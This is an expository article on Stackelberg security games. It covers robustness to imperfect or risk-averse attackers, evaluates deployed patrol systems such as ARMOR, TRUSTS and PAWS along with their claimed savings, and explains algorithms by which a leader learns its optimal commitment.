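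In the three-target game, both approaches recommend coverages of 0.625, 0.375 and 0, but the defender's payoffs differ. If the attacker watches, he strikes target 1 under the favourable tie-break, and she loses 1.875. If he can't watch, he can't always strike target 1 in equilibrium, because she would then keep the guard there. His strike probabilities must make her equally willing to guard either target. A guard saves her 5 at target 1 and 8 at target 2, so he strikes them with probabilities 8/13 and 5/13. Her expected loss is 8/13 × 1.875 + 5/13 × 5, or about 3.08 per attack. This is about 1.2 more than when he watches, because she can no longer influence his choice.

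The two strategies can come apart when a guard must follow a whole patrol. In an example from Korzhyk and colleagues, a single guard protects either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Targets 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker, unguarded** | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| **Attacker, guarded** | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| **Defender, unguarded** | 9 | −3 | 0 |
| **Defender, guarded** | 10 | −2 | 1 |

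If the attacker is watching, the defender runs each patrol half the time. Targets 1 and 2 are then each worth 3.5 to him, and he attacks target 1, which gives her 9.5. If he isn't watching, she always guards targets 1 and 2 because she knows he would never attack target 3 or 4. He then attacks target 2, and she gets −2.

Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random ten-target games for each of many settings and used a linear program to check whether the optimal commitment was part of any Nash equilibrium. With one attack and patrols of two or three targets, it generally failed the test in fewer than 6% of games, and the failures disappeared as the number of permitted patrols grew. This is encouraging for air marshals, who have to fly whole tours but can choose from many.

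The results were much worse when the attacker could strike two or three targets at once, even when each guard protected a single target. Suppose that a defender has one guard for three targets, and the attacker strikes two of them. She loses 11 if target 1 is struck unguarded and 10 if it is struck guarded. For targets 2 and 3, she loses 3 each if they are struck unguarded and nothing if they are guarded. The attacker gets 3 from target 1 and 2 from each of the others if they are unguarded, and a guard lowers each of these payoffs by 2. If he can see her strategy, she keeps the guard at target 1 two thirds of the time so that he strikes the other two, and she loses 5 on average. If he can't see it, her guard can't deter him. He always strikes target 1, she guards only the other two, where a guard reduces her losses more, and she loses 12.5 on average.

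Korzhyk and colleagues propose a larger game for a defender who is unsure whether the attacker can see her strategy. In this game, he sees it with some probability and otherwise sees nothing. If her optimal commitment is also a Nash strategy, it remains an equilibrium strategy whatever that probability is. If it isn't, her equilibrium strategy may be neither an optimal commitment nor a Nash strategy of the original game, and they leave the search for good algorithms to future work. An attacker may also see only part of what the defender does, for example marked police cars but not plainclothes officers. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) studies this case, in which she can commit only to what he observes.

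### Attackers who make mistakes

Game theorists usually model an imperfect decision-maker with quantal response, in which a player chooses better options more often but not always. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced it in 1995. Let U(t) be the attacker's expected payoff from target t, given its coverage. He strikes t with probability

q(t) = e^(λU(t)) / Σₛ e^(λU(s)),

where the sum runs over all targets s. The parameter λ measures how precisely he chooses. At λ = 0 he picks a target at random, and as λ grows he comes closer to always choosing the best one. Its size depends on the units of the payoffs, since doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ.

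In the three-target game, a defender with coverages of 0.62, 0.38 and 0 has an expected loss of 1.9 against a rational attacker. An attacker with λ = 1 strikes the three targets with probabilities of 42%, 39% and 19%. This raises the defender's expected loss to 2.92, mainly because she loses 4.96 when target 2 is attacked.

She can do better by moving some coverage to target 2. The best coverage against this attacker is about 0.53, 0.47 and 0. He then strikes target 2 only 16% of the time, and she loses 2.47. This calculation depends on how much she would lose at each target, because he strikes all of them with some probability, whereas ORIGAMI ignores her losses. It is also harder to solve, because there is no single reply for a linear program to fix and her payoff may have several local peaks.

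Thanh Nguyen and colleagues (2013) replaced the expected payoff in the formula with a subjective utility,

S(t) = w₁c(t) + w₂R(t) + w₃P(t),

where c(t) is the coverage, and R(t) and P(t) are the attacker's payoffs if the target is unguarded and guarded. The weights, which have to be estimated from data, describe how much attention he pays to each feature. A rational attacker multiplies the reward by the chance of getting it, whereas this one adds up the features separately, as someone using a rule of thumb might.

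The difference can be large. With weights of −10 on coverage and 0.4 on reward, an attacker facing coverages of 0.62, 0.38 and 0 strikes target 3 about 90% of the time because it is unguarded, even though it is worth the least to him.

### Experiments with human attackers

James Pita and colleagues (2010) had 218 people play 2,960 games modelled on security at Los Angeles International Airport. They compared six ways of computing the guards' strategy under four conditions, ranging from no observation of the guards to unlimited observation. Their own method, COBRA, assumes that people who have seen little of the guards lean towards believing every placement is equally likely, and that people may settle for any target nearly as good as the best. A version that combined both assumptions earned the defender significantly more than the earlier methods.

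The first assumption can be dangerous if it is wrong. Suppose the attacker in the three-target game believes that each target's coverage is halfway between its true value and one third. The defender can then cover target 1 with probability 0.79 and target 2 with probability 0.21. The attacker still prefers target 1, and she loses only 1.05. But if he sees the true coverages, he attacks target 2 and she loses 6.32. The defender is safer if she allows for the attacker's mistakes, but a strategy that exploits them leaves her exposed if he doesn't make them.

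Rong Yang and colleagues (2011) ran similar experiments to compare COBRA with two models from behavioural economics, quantal response and prospect theory. In prospect theory, people overweight small probabilities and dislike losses more than they like equal gains. Strategies based on quantal response did better than COBRA.

In 2012 Pita and colleagues introduced MATCH, which limits how much the defender loses when the attacker departs from his best choice, in proportion to how much he loses by departing. If a mistake barely lowers his payoff, it can lower hers only slightly. The method does not need to predict his mistakes. MATCH outperformed quantal response even when that model had a good deal of data to learn from, which raised the question of whether behavioural models were worth the effort.

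Nguyen and colleagues tested their subjective utility model against MATCH in 11,102 games with 547 people, and this time theirs did better. Most players were online workers, but some were security intelligence experts, who played more rationally. Against the experts, the model still did better than a strategy built for a perfectly rational attacker, though its lead over MATCH was smaller.

These experiments give good reason to doubt that a strategy built for a perfect attacker is best against people. They are weaker evidence for any particular set of weights, because the players had little at stake and a real attacker may spend months planning.

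### Unknown payoffs

The defender may also be wrong about what the attacker wants. She can allow for this by giving each of his payoffs a range instead of a single number, and assuming that he is rational but that his payoffs could lie anywhere in those ranges. He might then attack a target if its highest possible value to him under her coverage is at least as high as the lowest possible value of every other target. She chooses the coverage that gives her the best worst-case outcome over all the targets he might attack.

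Suppose the defender estimates that the three targets are worth 10, 6 and 3 to the attacker when unguarded, but each estimate could be off by 1 in either direction. If she covers target 1 with probability 0.62 and target 2 with probability 0.38, target 1 could be worth as little as 9 × 0.38 = 3.42 to him, and target 2 as much as 7 × 0.62 = 4.34. He might therefore strike target 2, and her expected loss would be 4.96. To rule this out, she needs to make target 1 more attractive at its lowest value than target 2 is at its highest. Coverages of 0.56 and 0.44 are just enough, and her expected loss is then never more than 2.2.

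This approach can be pessimistic, since it prepares for a combination of errors that may be very unlikely. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* describes several alternatives. A defender can minimise her regret, which here means the largest gap between what she earns and what she could have earned had she known the attacker's payoffs. In the three-target game, this gives the same coverage. She can also guard against a set of possible probability distributions over his payoffs, or against any reply that is close to optimal for him.

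### Attackers who dislike risk

An attacker may know all the payoffs and still not maximise his average. A poacher, for example, may prefer a site where he is sure to find something to one that is better on average but often empty. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* models this by letting each payoff depend on a state of the world, such as where the animals are, that neither player knows when choosing. Its main example of a risk-averse player values a random reward X, which equals Xₖ with probability pₖ, at

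−(1/θ) log Σₖ pₖ e^(−θXₖ).

A larger θ gives bad outcomes more weight, and as θ approaches zero the value approaches the average. At θ = 1, a site that gives 1 or 0 with equal probability is worth 0.38, so the poacher would rather have 0.4 for certain.

Such a follower may strictly prefer to mix. Suppose a poacher is hunting animals that are equally likely to be at either of two sites. If he chooses one site, he gets 1 or 0 with equal probability, which he values at 0.38. The model assumes that if he splits his effort evenly, he gets 0.5 wherever the animals are, which he values at 0.5. This assumption makes sense for a poacher who can set snares at both sites. It makes less sense for an attacker who strikes once, because tossing a coin to choose the site still leaves him with 1 or 0.

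Since the follower's best reply may be a mixture, the leader can't find her best commitment by solving one linear program for each of his actions. But with this measure of risk and a mild condition on the payoffs, he has exactly one best reply to each commitment, and it changes continuously with her strategy. Her payoff therefore has no sudden drops like the one in the matrix game.

The proof that even approximating the leader's optimum is NP-hard starts from the problem of dividing the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. The leader has one action for each node. The follower has two actions for each link, which he plays with a probability roughly proportional to the difference between the leader's probabilities for the link's two ends. He also has an action for each node, which he plays if she puts too much probability on that node. She earns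 the most when he plays link actions and nothing when he plays node actions, so she wants to play some nodes equally often and the others not at all, with as many links as possible between the two groups.

The experiment on wildlife data uses the GUARD poaching game set in Lobéké National Park. Its ten targets come from 1,592 recorded positions of four elephants between 2003 and 2007. In each state of the world, the animals are at one target, with a probability equal to that target's share of the recorded positions. Attackers with θ = 0 always struck a single target. At θ = 5, when each patrol covered one target, they struck their favourite target 17.5% of the time. The defender's best reply was to concentrate her patrols where elephants had been most common.

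The experiment then computed strategies from the first 70% of the data and evaluated them on the rest. Accounting for the players' attitudes to risk never did appreciably worse than ignoring them. It helped most when the attacker was very averse to risk and each patrol covered a single target, and hardly at all when patrols could cover several. But the defender always knew the attacker's true θ, so these results don't measure how much she would lose if she prepared for a cautious attacker and faced a bold one.

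### The price of robustness

The three-target game can be used to measure how much the defender gives up by being cautious. The table gives the defender's expected loss for four coverages, each best, or nearly best, under a different assumption about the attacker.

| Coverage of targets 1, 2, 3 | Prepared for | Loss if he is rational | Highest loss if his values are off by up to 1 | Loss if he follows quantal response, λ = 1 | Highest loss at any target |
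|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62, 0.38, 0 | a rational attacker | 1.90 | 4.96 | 2.92 | 4.96 |
| 0.56, 0.44, 0 | misjudged values | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.52 | 4.48 |
| 0.53, 0.47, 0 | quantal response | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.47 | 4.24 |
| 0.385, 0.615, 0 | any choice of target | 3.08 | 3.08 | 2.99 | 3.08 |

Each cautious strategy moves coverage from target 1, which the attacker values most, to target 2, where the defender has the most to lose. If the attacker is in fact rational, the defender's payoff falls by 0.30 when she allows for errors in his values, by 0.45 when she allows for mistakes, and by 1.18 when she assumes nothing about him. The last of these is the maximin strategy. In an example from Korzhyk and colleagues, it guarantees the defender −2 and earns her −1 against a rational attacker, whereas the Stackelberg strategy would earn her 0.

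Modest caution seems to sacrifice little by comparison. The coverage for misjudged values lowers the defender's payoff by 0.30 if the attacker is rational and raises it by 0.40 if he follows quantal response with λ = 1. It is the better of the two choices if she thinks the chance that he makes such mistakes is more than about 43%. This threshold is lower if she also doubts her estimates of his payoffs.

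## Did security games work where they were used?

Milind Tambe's research group at the University of Southern California (USC) built the five best-known systems that use security games to plan real patrols. Four serve American police forces and federal agencies, and the fifth serves wildlife rangers.

| System | Who used it | What it schedules | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ARMOR** | Los Angeles International Airport police | Checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and bomb-sniffing dogs in its eight terminals | August 2007 |
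| **IRIS** | Federal Air Marshal Service | Air marshals on international flights | October 2009 |
| **PROTECT** | Coast Guard | When boats go out, which sites they visit and what the crews do there | April 2011, in Boston |
| **TRUSTS** | Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department | Ticket inspections on trains and in stations | Field trial in 2013 |
| **PAWS** | Rangers in Malaysia and Uganda | Patrols against poaching | Field tests by 2016 |

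ARMOR, IRIS and PROTECT make different assumptions, as Jain, An and Tambe explain in *Security Games Applied to Real-World*. ARMOR allows for several types of attacker and uses the DOBSS solver. IRIS needs the faster ASPEN method because air marshals fly whole tours. PROTECT assumes that the attacker follows quantal response.

It is hard to establish which systems still run. CREATE (2019), a homeland-security research centre at USC, states in a fact sheet that the airport police, the air marshals and the Coast Guard all use versions of ARMOR. CREATE has revised the sheet since the Covid-19 pandemic began, but it gives no dates for the systems. CREATE is also not an independent source, since it funded ARMOR, as Gribben (2008) reported for USC. *Benefit-Cost Analysis of Tools, Technologies, and Knowledge Products (TTKPs)* (Maya, 2019) reports that the original program at the airport ran until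 2013 and a commercial version took over in 2014. Sinha and colleagues wrote in 2018 that PAWS had become part of ranger operations, but they list TRUSTS only as evaluated.

### Schedules compared on paper

The easiest test is to calculate the defender's expected payoff from different schedules, assuming the model is right. ARMOR's developers did this for the airport's dog patrols. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule gave the police a higher expected payoff than six teams on a uniformly random one. The ratio is similar in the three-target game, where a defender who spreads her guards evenly needs almost 1.9 of them to match the best use of one.

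ARMOR was bound to do at least as well as the alternatives in this comparison, because its schedule is by definition the best commitment against the attacker in the model. The calculation shows how much the police gain if real attackers resemble that attacker. Taylor and colleagues also found that the police's payoff hardly changed when the attacker broke ties at random or chose whichever of his best targets was worst for the police. The assumption that he breaks ties in their favour therefore probably did not matter much at the airport.

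### Before and after

Before ARMOR, the airport police ran one checkpoint a day, left it in place all day and moved it from road to road in a fixed order. Anyone who watched for a few weeks could predict where it would be. Afterwards they ran several checkpoints and moved them during the day. But their security budget grew at the same time and paid for the extra checkpoints, so any improvement could be due to the money as much as to the schedule.

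The published results are also limited. In January 2009, police at ARMOR's checkpoints made five arrests and found guns in seven stops, seizing 29 in all, 22 of them in a single stop. Taylor and colleagues call the figures encouraging but not conclusive. Interpreting them would require the number of cars stopped and the seizures from a comparable month before ARMOR. Even then, seizures could rise because the checkpoints had improved or because more people were carrying guns, and could fall because police were missing guns or because people had stopped bringing them.

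### Mock attackers and expert judgement

The Coast Guard had a team of mock attackers examine the patrols in Boston, and the developers compared PROTECT's schedules with human-made ones. Jain and colleagues mention both evaluations without giving figures. Mock attackers can find gaps the planners missed, but they can't show whether real attackers would have given up or gone to another port.

The people responsible for the airport have praised ARMOR. According to Taylor and colleagues, an assistant chief of the airport police testified to Congress that the airport had become safer over the previous year and a half, partly because of ARMOR. A team of Israeli transport-security experts called it a key part of the airport's defences. The police could override its schedules but chose not to. Experts would probably have noticed an obvious flaw, and an agency is unlikely to keep software that its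 officers distrust. But the officers and experts were no better placed than anyone else to know whether ARMOR had deterred attackers.

The most systematic use of expert judgement was on the Los Angeles Metro. *Security Games in the Field* (Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues, 2014) describes an exercise in which 80 officers in 23 teams protected ten stations. They followed schedules made by people for the first three hours of patrol and game-theoretic schedules for the next three. Every half hour, observers at each station rated 12 statements about its security. The game-theoretic schedules scored higher on every statement except one, about whether the schedule had kept officers from completing a task, which the observers could hardly judge. But the officers always used the game-theoretic schedules second, so practice or the change in time of day could have affected the ratings.

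The same group also tested patrols against ordinary crime. Over two days, two pairs of officers wrote five citations and made two arrests. The test did not compare the schedule with any other, so it shows only that officers could follow the plan.

### The fare-inspection trial

The Los Angeles Metro had no ticket barriers on the lines in question, so officers checked tickets on trains and platforms. The researchers assumed that a ticket cost $1.50, that the fine was $100, and that riders knew how often officers checked each trip. A rider would not buy a ticket if the chance of meeting an officer was below 1.5%. The sheriff's department wanted to maximise its income from tickets and fines, which made the game zero-sum.

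The first version of TRUSTS gave officers a fixed timetable, which failed whenever they stopped to write a citation or help a passenger and missed the next train. In simulations with six patrol units, a 5% chance of such delays raised fare evasion from 11% to 74% if officers abandoned the timetable after a delay, and to 44% if they improvised. The researchers therefore replaced the timetable with a plan that gives the probability of each possible next step for every station and time. A smartphone app gave officers a new schedule from wherever they were. With this plan, delays barely raised evasion in the simulations.

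The field trial ran for 21 weekdays in July and August 2013 on the Blue Line, which has 22 stations. Two officers patrolled for up to two hours a day. They followed game-theoretic schedules on 11 days (855 minutes in total) and uniformly random ones on ten (765 minutes). The researchers did not tell them which kind they were following.

| Average per 30 minutes | Game-theoretic schedule | Random schedule |
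|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.77 | 60.85 |
| Warnings | 10.42 | 6.48 |
| Citations | 5.03 | 3.07 |
| All captures, including arrests | 15.52 | 9.55 |

The game-theoretic schedules led to 63% more captures than the random ones, even though officers could improve on the random schedules by leaving a location they thought unpromising and asking for a new schedule from a better one. They did this on eight of the ten days with random schedules and never with game-theoretic ones. The developers take this as a sign that the officers were satisfied with the game-theoretic schedules. The changes also made the random schedules harder to beat, although moving may have taken some time away from checking.

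The extra captures came almost entirely from checking more people. Officers caught about 16% of the passengers they checked under both kinds of schedule, but the model sent them to busier trains and stations than the random schedule did. A rule that sends officers wherever the crowds are might therefore provide part of the benefit without game theory. The researchers recognised this but had no time to test it. They expected such a rule to fail once riders learned where the officers would be.

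The differences were statistically significant, but the test probably overstates their certainty. The researchers treated each half-hour patrol segment as independent, but segments from the same day share the same officers, crowds and weather. The number of days, 21, is therefore a better measure of the amount of evidence.

The trial was also too short to measure deterrence, because riders could not have learned the odds of inspection from a few hours of patrols a day. The schedule still made sense, since the optimal commitment in a zero-sum game does not depend on anyone observing it. But had the trial continued, the number of captures would have become misleading, because a schedule that persuaded everyone to buy a ticket would catch nobody.

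### Poaching patrols

PAWS uses past patrol records to predict where poachers are likely to strike, then uses a game to plan patrols around those predictions. Sinha and colleagues write that researchers evaluated it extensively in Malaysia and in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park, but they give no figures. Later field tests in Uganda and Cambodia mainly examined the predictions. Rangers patrolled areas that the software rated as high or low risk and found more signs of poaching in the high-risk ones. This is good evidence that the model can predict where poachers go. Testing whether the game adds anything would require comparing its patrols with those of experienced rangers who had the same predictions.

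A method from Malaysia that uses no game theory has produced clearer results. *Catching needles in haystacks* (Pickles, 2026) describes a decade of patrols in the Kenyir Core Area, 1,200 square kilometres of mountain forest that matter greatly to the recovery of the Malayan tiger. Pickles works for the conservation group Panthera and co-authored a 2016 paper on deploying PAWS.

His method draws on search theory, the study of how to find a hidden object with limited effort. In the first stage, rangers map the terrain that poachers use, turn it into a network of priority routes, and track how long each route has gone without a patrol. When a patrol finds fresh signs of an incursion, it switches to the second stage and searches a smaller area along planned lines until it finds the poachers' camp.

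After rangers adopted the method, they detected 50% of active incursions, up from 16%, and their success rate in locating the active camp rose from 20% to 56%. The number of patrol teams did not change. If the camp figure covers only incursions that rangers had already detected, the share of all incursions in which they found the camp rose from about 3% to 28%.

These gains are large, and the constant number of teams rules out the alternative explanation for the airport figures. But the study is a before-and-after comparison over many years, during which rangers gained experience and poachers may have changed their habits. The count also omits incursions that nobody noticed, so the true detection rates were probably lower in both periods.

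The main theoretical difference is that search theory treats the poacher as hidden, whereas a security game treats him as someone who reacts to patrols. Suppose rangers have three routes and always patrol the one they have neglected longest. A poacher who sees them pass knows that they won't return to his route on either of the next two patrols. If they chose routes at random, the chance of this would be only 4/9. The fixed rule is a weakness if poachers watch the rangers, but in dense forest they may see very little. The Malaysian results show that rangers can make large gains from better knowledge of the terrain and better search technique, but they don't show that game theory is unnecessary, because no trial has compared the two approaches in the same forest.

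### Did the systems save over 100 million dollars?

Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) write in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* that security games have saved the US government more than $100 million. The paper, which Tambe coauthored, uses this record to support a proposal for auditing AI systems. It cites two studies by CREATE's team of economists and risk analysts.

*Assessing the Benefits and Costs of Homeland Security Research* (2019) estimates a median net benefit of about $385 million for ten research products, with a range from $54 million to $877 million. Only two of the ten, ARMOR and PROTECT, are security games. Together they account for about $64 million, while two thirds of the total comes from a model that predicts coastal flooding.

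The other is Scott Farrow and Detlof von Winterfeldt's *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies* (2020), which estimates the value of the airport patrols and the scheduling of air marshals. CREATE later listed its estimates for all three systems together in *Centers of Excellence Landscape III* (von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues, 2022).

| System | Cost | Median net benefit | What the benefit consists of |
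|---|---|---|---|
| **ARMOR** | $1.1 million | $29.0 million | Lower staffing costs, and a few extra seizures |
| **PROTECT** | $0.7 million | $35.5 million | Less vulnerable ports at the same cost |
| **IRIS** | $1.8 million | $529.8 million | Better protection of flights |

The three estimates add up to $594 million, well above the claimed $100 million. But 89% of that total comes from IRIS, and without it the sum falls well short of the claim. Only the ARMOR estimate consists mainly of money that an agency might not have to spend. The other two are dollar values for extra security, which can be worth paying for but doesn't return money to the government.

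Even ARMOR's saving depends on an assumption about what the airport police would have spent without it. In Maya's calculation, they need two teams instead of four, which saves about $3.03 million a year when a quarter of the hours are overtime. Extra seizures of drugs and weapons add $145,000 a year. The ten-year total is $31.8 million, about 95% of it from halving the staff. The median in the table is slightly lower because it allows for uncertainty in the inputs. According to Taylor and colleagues, though, the police went from one checkpoint a day to several, with a larger budget. Both accounts can be true if the same protection would have taken twice as many officers without ARMOR, but the police might never have chosen to pay for them.

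For IRIS, Farrow and von Winterfeldt use a standard economic model of how cost and risk change with the level of security. They conclude that if the agency behaves rationally, one can value a relative increase in security without knowing the absolute level. The reasoning seems to be that a rational agency buys protection until the last dollar spent brings a dollar of benefit, so one can infer from its spending how much it values a little more protection.

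An opinion article in Wired estimates that the air marshal service costs more than $1 billion a year, including the seats that airlines must give up, and returns less than ten cents of benefit per dollar. If that is right, the protection is worth far less than is spent on it, and IRIS is less valuable too. The article doesn't assess IRIS, however, and better scheduling could still be a cheap way to improve a poor programme.

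The PROTECT figure covers six years of past use and four years of projected use. Von Winterfeldt and colleagues acknowledge the uncertainty and say that estimating benefits was the hardest part of the work. Benefits exceeded costs in all 25 of their case studies, partly because of how the cases were selected. Coast Guard staff, for example, chose products they thought were likely to succeed and to matter.

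The $100 million figure is best read as an estimate, made by the centre that funded ARMOR, of the value of the extra security and avoided costs. The studies that Kim and colleagues cite include no audit tracing that sum through an agency's accounts.

### Why better evidence is hard to get

Attacks on airports, flights and ports are so rare that counting them reveals little about whether a security schedule works. Suppose an airport would suffer one attack every 20 years on average, and a new schedule halves that rate. The chance of ten years without an attack is about 61% under the old schedule and 78% under the new one, so a decade without one is only weak evidence that the new schedule is better. Fare evasion and poaching are common enough to measure, so the informative trials were run on trains and in forests.

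Deterrence is even harder to measure, because the attacks a patrol prevents leave no record. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the Transportation Security Administration could measure how well it detected and disrupted threats but had no method to measure deterrence. This applied to airport dog teams and air marshals, whose main purpose is to deter. The agency worked on the problem from 2018 to 2021 on GAO's recommendation.

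The developers have never claimed conclusive proof that their systems work. Taylor and colleagues say that switching a system on and off on different days would be impractical and possibly unethical, and that agencies keep much of the relevant data secret. They recommend judging a system by how much it reduces risk compared with the alternative, using several kinds of imperfect evidence. *Security Applications* (2009) adds that laboratory experiments leave out features of the real problem. For the Los Angeles Metro, the researchers proposed a trial of about a year to see how riders adapt, but noted that police forces avoid long experiments because these interfere with everyday security.

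That defence is reasonable for airports and flights but weaker for fare inspection, where a longer trial would put nobody's life at risk and could include a schedule that simply follows the crowds.

The payoffs are also uncertain, because they come from interviews with security experts and nobody can check them against what attackers want. Taylor and colleagues tested how sensitive the schedules were to the payoffs by quadrupling the police's losses from successful attacks. The schedules for one and three checkpoints stayed the same, and the schedule for two changed only slightly. This is weak evidence that errors in the payoffs are harmless, because the best coverage often doesn't depend on the defender's losses at all, as the three-target game shows. Errors in the attacker's payoffs are more dangerous, since he may then strike a target the defender did not expect.

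## How can a leader learn the best commitment by watching the follower?

A leader who doesn't know the follower's payoffs can still find her best commitment if she can play many times. She commits to a strategy, sees his reply and tries another. In the matrix game, she might commit to Top first and see him reply Left, then commit to Bottom and see him reply Right. His reply must therefore change at some value of p, the probability of Bottom, between 0 and 1. As before, she wants to set p just high enough to get Right.

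The leader can find the follower's switching point by binary search. In each trial, she commits to the midpoint of the interval that must contain it and uses his reply to decide which half to keep.

| Trial | Probability of Bottom | His reply | The switching point lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Left | 0.5 and 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | Right | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | Right | 0.5 and 0.625 |
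| 4 | 0.5625 | Right | 0.5 and 0.5625 |
| 7 | 0.508 | Right | 0.5 and 0.508 |

The first trial happens to land on the tie, and the table covers the case where he breaks it against her. After seven trials she can play Bottom with probability 65/128, which earns her 3.492. This is 1/128 short of the Stackelberg value of 3.5, and each further trial halves the gap.

If the follower's payoffs have a limited number of digits, the leader can find the exact switching point. With payoffs between 0 and 1 given to two decimal places, the switching point is a fraction with a denominator of at most 200. Two different such fractions are at least 1/39,800 apart, so after 16 trials only one remains possible. Each extra decimal place adds about seven trials.

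The search works only if the follower answers each commitment as though the game ended there. Letchford and colleagues, who first studied the problem, assume that a new follower arrives every round or that the same one never looks ahead. A follower who knows that the leader is studying him may prefer to mislead her, which the next section covers. A follower who learns from experience is also a problem, because he reacts to everything she has played and not just to her latest commitment. According to *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria* (2025), getting one common kind of learner to respond to the latest commitment alone takes exponentially more rounds.

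### Finding every region

With three leader actions, the regions in which the follower's reply stays the same make up a triangle, and their boundaries are lines instead of points. Letchford and colleagues find them as follows:

1. The leader commits to random mixtures until she has seen every reply at least once.
2. For each reply, she keeps an estimate of its region that is too large. At first, every estimate is the whole triangle.
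3. If two estimates overlap, she tries a mixture in the overlap. His reply differs from at least one of the two, so she searches between this mixture and one that she knows produces the other reply. Both ends lie inside the same estimate, so no boundary she already knows can separate them, and the one she hits is new.
4. She tries mixtures close to that point to find others on the same boundary, draws the line through them and trims the estimates.

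When no estimates of the regions overlap, the leader knows them all and can solve one linear program for each of the follower's replies, as she would if she had known his payoffs from the start.

The method takes on the order of (n log n)/V + mn²L trials, where m is the number of leader actions, n is the number of follower actions, L is the number of binary digits in a payoff, and V is the share of the triangle that the smallest region occupies. The first term can be very large because a region can be very small. Suppose the follower in the matrix game has a third action, Middle, that always gives him a payoff of 0.5001. It is his best response only when p is between 0.4999 and 0.5001, so a random trial finds it about once in 5,000 attempts. Each extra zero before the final 1 in that payoff makes the search ten times longer.

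In a security game, the leader can have too many actions to search directly, since there can be trillions of ways to place even ten guards. In *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* (2014), Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia searched instead over coverages, the probabilities that each of the n targets is guarded. Their defender observes only whether the attacker still strikes a given target as the coverage changes. A general method for optimising over an unknown convex region then uses these observations to optimise the coverage, without needing to locate the region's boundaries.

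To discover new targets, the leader computes the best coverage assuming that the follower will strike only targets she has already seen him strike, and leaves the others almost unprotected. If he strikes a new one, she adds it to the list. If he doesn't, then under her best strategy he strikes a target already on the list, so she can stop looking. The number of trials grows as n^6.5, where n is the number of targets. For 100 targets that is 10 trillion trials, before a further factor for precision. This proves that the number of trials need not grow exponentially, but the method is not practical.

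### Checking the corners

Peng, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To*, replaced the random search for hidden regions with a systematic one. The leader finds the boundaries between the replies she has seen, then tests every corner of the resulting regions. The follower's gain from switching from a known reply to an unseen one is linear in the leader's mixture, so if the unseen reply is better anywhere in a region, it is better at one of the corners. In the matrix game with Middle, a leader who has found the boundary at one half tests that point once and sees the follower play Middle, however narrow Middle's region is.

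The number of corners doesn't depend on the number of digits, but it can grow exponentially with the number of actions. With m leader actions and n replies, it is at most n times C(m + n, m), where C(m + n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things out of m + n. This bound is 2,860 for three leader actions and ten replies, and more than 2 trillion for 20 of each.

No method can avoid this in every game. Peng and colleagues describe a contrived game in which one reply gives the leader a very large payoff, but the follower chooses it only if she mixes almost evenly over one particular half of her actions. She already knows everything else about his payoffs, so his other replies don't help her find that half. Each trial can test at most one half, and with 20 actions there are 184,756 possible halves.

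Security games have more structure, so one trial per target can replace the check of all the corners. Suppose the defender in the three-target game has seen attacks only on targets 1 and 2. She leaves target 3 uncovered and covers target 1 as much as she can without driving the attacker away from it, which puts coverage of about 0.62 on target 1 and 0.38 on target 2. The attacker still strikes target 1. No other coverage that keeps target 1 more attractive to him than target 2 would make target 3 more attractive relative to target 1, so she can rule out an attack on target 3 throughout that region. This reduces the number of trials to about n³L, or a million times L for 100 targets. Later work reduced this to roughly linear growth in n.

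The follower may have several best responses at a corner, and Peng and colleagues' method still assumes that it picks whichever one the method requires. *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues, 2024) removes this assumption by testing a point slightly inside the corner. If that point is close enough to the corner, the follower's reply there is also a best response at the corner.

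They also found a flaw in how the earlier method picks random mixtures. A mixture with unlimited digits can land arbitrarily close to a boundary, and binary search needs one more trial each time the distance halves. In their example, the number of trials becomes exponential in L. They instead draw mixtures with a limited number of digits, which keeps the searches short but introduces a small, controllable chance of failure.

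| Method | Game | Trials, ignoring constants and some logarithms | Main assumptions about the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letchford and colleagues | Any | (n log n)/V + mn²L | No two boundaries coincide |
| Blum and colleagues | Security | n^6.5 L | Guards can skip stops; no region is tiny |
| Peng and colleagues | Any | mn²L + n C(m + n, m) | No coinciding boundaries or tiny regions; convenient ties |
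| Peng and colleagues | Security | n³L | The same, and guards can skip stops |
| Bacchiocchi and colleagues | Any | n²(m⁷L + C(m + n, m)) | None of these |

A follower who makes mistakes can be easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one, whose choices show which action he prefers but not by how much. If he follows quantal response with λ = 1 in the matrix game, he plays Left against Top 73% of the time. Those odds of 2.72 to 1 mean that Left is worth 1 more to him. Observing him against Bottom gives the leader the other difference, and she can calculate the switching point from the two. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) proves that m observed mixtures are enough in any game, however many actions he has. But each observation takes a few hundred rounds if she sees only one choice per round, so binary search is quicker in a game this small.

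### What learning costs when followers vary

The number of trials doesn't measure how much the leader loses while she experiments. In the matrix game, her first two trials and the seven in the table earn her 4.49 less in total than playing the best commitment nine times would have. This shortfall against the best fixed commitment is called her regret. A learner is "no-regret" if its average regret per round goes to zero.

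*Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2015) studies a defender who meets a new attacker in each of T rounds. Every attacker is one of k types whose payoffs she knows, but an adversary may choose the order in which they arrive. General methods for this kind of problem need a finite list of options, but she has infinitely many coverages to choose from. As with a single follower, the best choice lies at a corner of one of the regions, so she needs to consider only the corners or points just beside them.

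In the matrix game, the ordinary and reluctant followers switch to Right at probabilities of one half and three quarters, so the leader needs to consider only 0, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. She scores each by what it would have earned so far and plays the high-scoring ones more often. If she sees each follower's type after the round, she can update every score. In a security game with n targets and k attacker types, her regret over T rounds is then at most about √(T n² k log(nk)).

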